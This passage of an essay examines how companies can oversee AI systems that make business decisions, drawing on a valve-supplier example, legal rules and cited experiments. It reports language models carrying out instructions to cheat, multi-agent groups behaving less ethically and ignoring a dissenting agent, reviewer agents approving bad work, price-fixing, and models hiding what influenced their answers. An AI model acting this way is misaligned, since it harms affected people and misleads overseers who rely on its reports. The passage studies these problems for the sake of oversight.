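| End of June | Deliveries are on time and the company has saved $60,000 | Whether the new valves are wearing out faster |
| September | Complaints about leaks have risen from the usual 4 a month to 7 | Whether the rise is chance, since 7 or more would come up about one month in nine anyway |
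| November | The leaks and the cost of repairs | How the old supplier's valves would have done in the same months |

The March test was weaker than it looked. It lasted one week, so a seal that fails after six months would have passed. Even if 3% of the valves had been faulty from the start, there was a 22% chance that all 50 samples would pass (0.97⁵⁰).

A reviewer would call the change a success in June and a mistake in November, but the quality of the decision depends on what the AI executive could have found out in March. The decision may have been sound if the supplier switched to a cheaper rubber in August. But if a trade magazine had reported leaks at another customer in February, a careful buyer would have found the article.

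A decision that went wrong because of something nobody wrote down is harder to audit. Suppose a plant changed valve suppliers and the new valves proved less reliable. Perhaps the old supplier's foreman used to phone whenever a batch looked doubtful, and the plant set that batch aside. Part of the old valves' reliability came from those calls, but nobody knew to ask the new supplier for them. An auditor with a checklist would find nothing missing from the file, though an experienced buyer might have been reluctant to leave the old supplier without being able to say why.

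### Targets and unwritten norms

The head of purchasing probably gave the AI executive a target, such as cutting the cost of parts by 10%. She would also expect it to follow unwritten norms, for instance about how hard to press a small supplier. A target makes it easier to get results without asking how the system achieved them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports experiments that tested this.

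Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person would earn about 35 cents on average, and someone who always reported a six would earn 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. Those who delegated gave their instructions in one of three ways:

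| Who reported, and how people instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| People reported their own rolls | 95% |
| The machine followed a rule that the person wrote for each number on the die | about 75% |
| The machine learned from example data that the person chose | about 50% |
| The machine followed a dial that the person set between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

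In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were almost the same. People who turned the dial toward profit never had to tell the machine to lie. Half of the people who selected example data for the machine chose data that contained cheating. A company that trains an AI executive only on the records of its most profitable buyers might likewise get conduct that nobody would have ordered.

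Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, for both human agents and language models. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people asked for no more of it from machines than from humans. Across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, the language models carried out roughly 60% to 95% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40%, even though complying earned them more.

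A flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, reduced the models' compliance with dishonest requests more than a reminder that dishonesty is unfair did. So a company can use bans to help prevent particular wrongs, such as the price-fixing that AI systems agreed to in Vending-Bench, but only if someone has foreseen them.

The experiment involved tiny sums, and the models it used (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, so current systems may refuse more often. But everyone in the experiment knew what honesty required, whereas managers often disagree about where hard bargaining becomes unfair. That disagreement gives a person who sets a target more room to avoid the question.

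### Groups of agents and single agents

Companies often divide an AI executive's work among several agents, as Anthropic did with its shop. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents with a single agent running on the same model. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, used 12 tasks in which worse behavior could bring better business results.

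Ten of the twelve tasks were consulting jobs based on cases in which US agencies had penalized companies. In one, a regional bank wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide had pursued by discriminating against borrowers. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and false articles attracted more views. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

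Groups running on Claude Opus 4.1 got better business results than the single agent but behaved worse. Shen and colleagues repeated the test with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how far the groups fell below the single agent on an ethics score from 0 to 1:

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |

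A language model graded the consulting proposals. People also rated 74 of them without knowing which came from groups, and they too found the groups' proposals worse (0.38 against 0.72). The single agent sometimes refused the job, but this accounts for only about a fifth of the gap in consulting.

The transcripts suggest why groups did worse. An agent that handled the whole job considered whom the work might hurt, but one told only to search the web or project revenue usually did not. Agents with these narrower tasks also tended to overlook constraints that nobody had written into their part of the job. When one agent in a consulting group raised an objection, the others sometimes ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In the valve example, one agent might compare prices, another check delivery times and a third draft the contract, and none of them would ask why the new supplier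 was so cheap.

The gap varies with the model and the task. It nearly closed on two kinds of task with a better model, and it was mostly absent in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, though GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. A company can't tell from tests of one agent how a group will behave, so it has to test the group.

### Approval that becomes routine

A second agent may be a weak safeguard. In the software tasks, reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one case, an agent asked another to approve a strategy that recommended as much misinformation as possible. The second agent had written a more balanced program, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make the other agents less careful. Seymour Cash, the AI boss in Anthropic's shop, also approved most of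 what it reviewed.

People also follow bad advice from machines. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business case designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to point to one answer, while details in interviews with the company's staff pointed to another. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI found the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. The case resembles the billing project, where the figures were on file but the most important information came from conversation.

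Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%.

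Improving an AI system can make people worse at reviewing its output. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess job applications with AI help of varying quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with a weaker one. Managers may already be inclined to defer to AI. In *The rise of AI board members* (2026), Bana and Julka cite a study by the software company SAP in which about 74% of executives had more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends.

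A conscientious reviewer also faces pressure toward routine approval, because most of her objections can be mistaken when bad proposals are rare. Suppose an AI executive makes 1,000 proposals a year and 20 are bad. The reviewer objects to 12 of those 20, and also to 5% of the good ones, which is 49. About four fifths of her objections are then mistaken, and each one takes up somebody's time. Colleagues will quickly notice this, but they won't see the valve leaks she prevented by blocking a bad supplier, so she will probably learn to object less.

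A company can measure how attentive its reviewers are by inserting proposals with known flaws and counting how many they catch. This works for flaws that someone can create on purpose, such as a wrong total or a missing safety certificate. It is a poor measure of whether a reviewer would sense that a supplier is a bad fit.

### Explanations and reasons

The AI executive's proposal in March included reasons, which the head of purchasing presumably read, but those reasons may not have determined the choice. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models a series of example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then picked A more often on new questions and justified it with arguments that didn't mention the pattern.

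Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they can leave out the same kind of influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked models questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favored a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates for current models may be quite different.

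People do this too, like the shoppers who picked the stockings on the right and praised their quality. A reviewer therefore has reason to treat the parts of an explanation differently. She can recalculate the $240,000 saving and phone the supplier to confirm the price. But if the system favored this supplier because its name came first in the list, the proposal might not mention it.

With an AI system, she can test for that directly. She can give it the March file again with the suppliers in a different order, or with the new supplier's country changed, and see whether the recommendation changes. She also has to rerun the original file, since the system's answers vary by chance. If the recommendation changes in 8 of 20 reruns of the altered file, and much less often with the original, the order or the country mattered, regardless of the system's explanation. The test works only if the company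 has kept the complete file and the same version of the model, and it finds only influences that someone thinks to vary.

An explanation can also describe work that nobody did, like the progress reports in Ratliff's startup. Poor work can be harder to spot than invented work. If the AI executive compared only three suppliers, its proposal may read as well as one based on thirty, and the head of purchasing would have to look beyond the proposal to find out how many it compared.

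### Whom the law holds responsible

Company law mostly avoids having to judge machines by requiring people to be in charge. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where section 141(b) of the corporation statute requires every director to be a human being (a "natural person"). Most countries have a similar rule, according to Bana and Julka, writing for the International Bar Association. The United Kingdom requires at least one human director. Directors may take advice from an AI system, but they can't hand over their duties of care and loyalty to it.

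Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, argues that Delaware should stop requiring directors to be human, because AI directors could do things that human directors can't and the usual justifications for the rule fail. One justification seems hard to dismiss, though. A court can order a human director to pay damages, but an AI system has no money of its own and no career to protect.

The rule restricts only who may sit on a board, so an AI executive can legally set prices or choose suppliers beneath a human board. The board must then monitor what happens. Under a line of Delaware cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors are liable if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. A 2023 decision about McDonald's extended this duty to officers, such as a head of purchasing, within their own areas.

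Shareholders rarely win such cases because they have to prove bad faith. One leaking valve would be far from enough to prove it. As of May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). As a matter of common sense, though not yet of law, I think a board would be in a weak position if its only reports about an AI executive came from that executive.

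The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, notes that section 141(e) also protects directors who rely in good faith on management and experts. Whether an AI system can count as such an expert is unsettled.

The European Union regulates some decisions about workers more directly:

| EU rule | Decisions it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person | In force since May 2018 |
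| Platform Work Directive | Automated management of people who work through platforms, such as delivery riders | National laws due by December 2, 2026 |
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Many uses in hiring, promotion, dismissal and monitoring | From December 2, 2027 |

The AI Act's rules for these systems would have applied from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's timeline also shows the postponement. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that not every AI system used in employment counts as high-risk. The rules will require companies to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, and the Act mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

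The Platform Work Directive requires meaningful human oversight of automated task allocation and evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The EU Platform Work Directive*. A person's signature alone may not satisfy the EU's data protection rules either. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

The Stockholm café's agent, which screened and interviewed applicants, would probably fall under the AI Act's high-risk rules from December 2027. The valve decision would not, because it doesn't concern anyone's job. For most of what an AI executive might do, the law requires a responsible person but lets the company decide how that person should check the work.

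### AI directors and chief executives

Several organizations have announced that an AI system has joined their board or become their chief executive. In August 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft appointed Tang Yu, an AI-powered virtual character, as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. But the company's announcement described Tang Yu as a data hub and analytical tool that would support decisions, which is an advisory role.

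Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, made a stronger claim in *First in the Region* (2025), which presented its system SKAI as an independent board member with voting rights. SKAI analyzes regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. Its first board meeting was on October 17, 2025.

That vote may be open to legal challenge. Kazakh law allows only a natural person to serve on the board of a joint-stock company, as Unicase Law Firm's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) points out. When minority shareholders asked, the fund cited a law under which its sole shareholder, the government, elects the board. Unicase replies that this law covers who elects directors, not who is eligible. Directors also may not delegate their work, yet a person would have to upload SKAI's documents and sign its ballot whenever the board votes in writing. Unicase advises investors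 to ask for compensation in case a court overturns a decision that SKAI took part in.

Official documents describe SKAI's role differently. The 2025 notice to the stock exchange called it an independent director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of the fund's later reporting, lists it separately from the four independent directors. A draft share prospectus for the state railway, HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes it as an additional member "on a pilot basis".

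Even a valid vote would give SKAI little power. The board has eight members including SKAI. If all of them vote, SKAI can change the result only by creating a tie when the seven people split four to three.

Among these systems and two others, the grandest titles go with the least authority:

| System | Title | Do its choices take effect if no person acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Yu | Rotating chief executive | Not according to the announcement, which describes support for decisions |
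| Aiden Insight, at an Abu Dhabi investment company | Board observer | No, it has no vote |
| SKAI | Board member with voting rights | No, it has at most one vote in eight |
| Luna, at Andon Labs' San Francisco store | Store manager | Yes, for prices and stock |

### Limits, forecasts and named owners

A company that gives an AI executive real authority can limit the damage from judgment it can't inspect. A spending limit is the simplest safeguard, but it would not have stopped the valve decision, which reduced spending. The loss came from repairs nobody had budgeted for. A limit on a decision's worst-case loss would fit better, though someone has to estimate that loss. Limits on one kind of transaction can also push a system toward another, as when discounts in Anthropic's shop fell and refunds tripled.

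The company could have made the change easier to reverse by moving a fifth of its orders to the new supplier and waiting until November. This has a price. Over eight months, the full change saves $160,000 and the trial only $32,000, so caution costs $128,000. If the valves fail, and the damage is proportional to the number sold, the trial avoids $720,000 of the $900,000 loss. It is therefore worthwhile if the chance of failure is above

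128,000/720,000 ≈ 18%

Somebody still has to judge whether the chance is above or below 18%. A trial is most useful when problems appear quickly, because the company gives up little while it waits.

Forecasts are a better way to check judgment that nobody can explain. In March, the AI executive would have to record a probability that more than 1% of the valves will leak by November. When the result is known, the company calculates

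score = (forecast − result)²

where the result is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 if the valves hold and 0.9025 if they leak. One score means little, since events with a 5% chance do happen. But if the system gives 100 unrelated decisions a 5% chance of failure and 15 fail, its forecasts are almost certainly too optimistic, because an accurate forecaster would see that many failures less than once in a thousand such sets.

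A system can record forecasts and have them scored against outcomes without stating its reasons, so the method can test tacit judgment. The record also keeps anyone from later changing what they said they expected. But the method covers only the outcomes that somebody thought to ask about, and a company can't score a forecast about a supplier it didn't choose. A system could also score well by proposing only safe changes. Companies could add a blind review. In purchasing, for example, experienced buyers could grade the system's recorded proposals and forecasts before they know what happened.

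With a record of such scores, a company can extend authority in stages. For example, an AI executive might first recommend discounts, then set small ones, then larger ones. Even 300 decisions without a serious failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. The company could record 300 discount decisions in a few weeks, but would need decades to record as many supplier changes of this size. A new version of the model also makes the old record less informative. In Shen and colleagues' tests, one upgrade nearly closed the gap between groups and single agents on sepsis treatment, but improved both by the same amount on news recommendations, leaving that gap unchanged.

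Every decision also needs a named person who answers for it. If that person has no time to read the proposals and no power to stop them, the name only tells everyone whom to blame. A draft Delaware bill shows how lawmakers might turn this and other safeguards into rules. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the artificial intelligence company, which an AI agent manages. It is not law, and legislators will probably not take it up before 2027. Its main provisions are:

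- The company has exactly one owner, who owes it duties of loyalty and care.
- The agent documents every action in a signed record.
- The owner keeps a minimum amount of capital in the company and must be able to shut the agent down.
- The law presumes that the company knows any fact the agent has or could derive from its training.
- Companies can operate only in a supervised trial program that lasts 30 months.

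The presumption of knowledge would have mattered in Anthropic's shop, where the agents nearly agreed to an illegal onion contract even though the model could probably have stated the law. The presumption would not help with the foreman's phone calls, which were not in any model's training data. The state could also inspect everything the agent received and produced, which would let an auditor reconstruct what the agent knew in March.

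Delaware's Secretary of State and the founder of Norm Ai argue in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity for AI creates a definite entity to hold responsible and to seek damages from. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the Secretary of State would run the program and Norm Ai is building it. The draft is also unclear about who pays the company's debts. It generally protects the owner from them, but it requires the owner to add capital whenever the company's assets no longer exceed its liabilities by the minimum amount, and it lets creditors enforce this. Read literally, this requirement removes much of the owner's protection.

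### Human executives are opaque too

Defenders of AI executives can reply that nobody can inspect a human executive's judgment either. Bana and Julka note that boards rely on information from the managers they are supposed to oversee. People also misreport their own reasons. A human buyer might have chosen the same valves, and by November she might sincerely but wrongly remember having had doubts. Even a whole career is often too short to distinguish skill from luck.

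Much of this is right, and in some ways an AI executive is easier to audit than a human one. A company can store everything the AI read and rerun its decision with one fact changed, which is impossible with a person. But the reply fails because companies rely less on understanding how human executives think than on other controls, several of which are weaker or missing when the executive is a machine.

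People can refuse dishonest orders. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, most human agents would not carry out an order to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. A dishonest manager who needs ten subordinates has to find ten who will go along. Human executives can also lose their jobs, savings or freedom, and they know this when they decide.

Human errors are partly independent. If one buyer misjudges a valve supplier, a buyer at another company may not. But companies that use the same AI system may all switch to that supplier's valves in the same month, and an AI reviewer built on the same model may approve every order.

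Staff may also behave differently when a machine supervises them. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people reported die rolls to a human or a machine that checked for cheating. When they didn't know how the checking worked, they cheated more if the checker was a machine. Opacity a company tolerates in a human manager could therefore do more harm in an AI executive.

Human buyers also learn things through informal conversation. If a human buyer had dropped the old supplier, the foreman would probably have made an awkward call, and he might have mentioned the doubtful batches he used to warn the plant about. He is unlikely to pass this on when a purchasing system makes the decision, unless the company has given him the number of a person who can still change the order.
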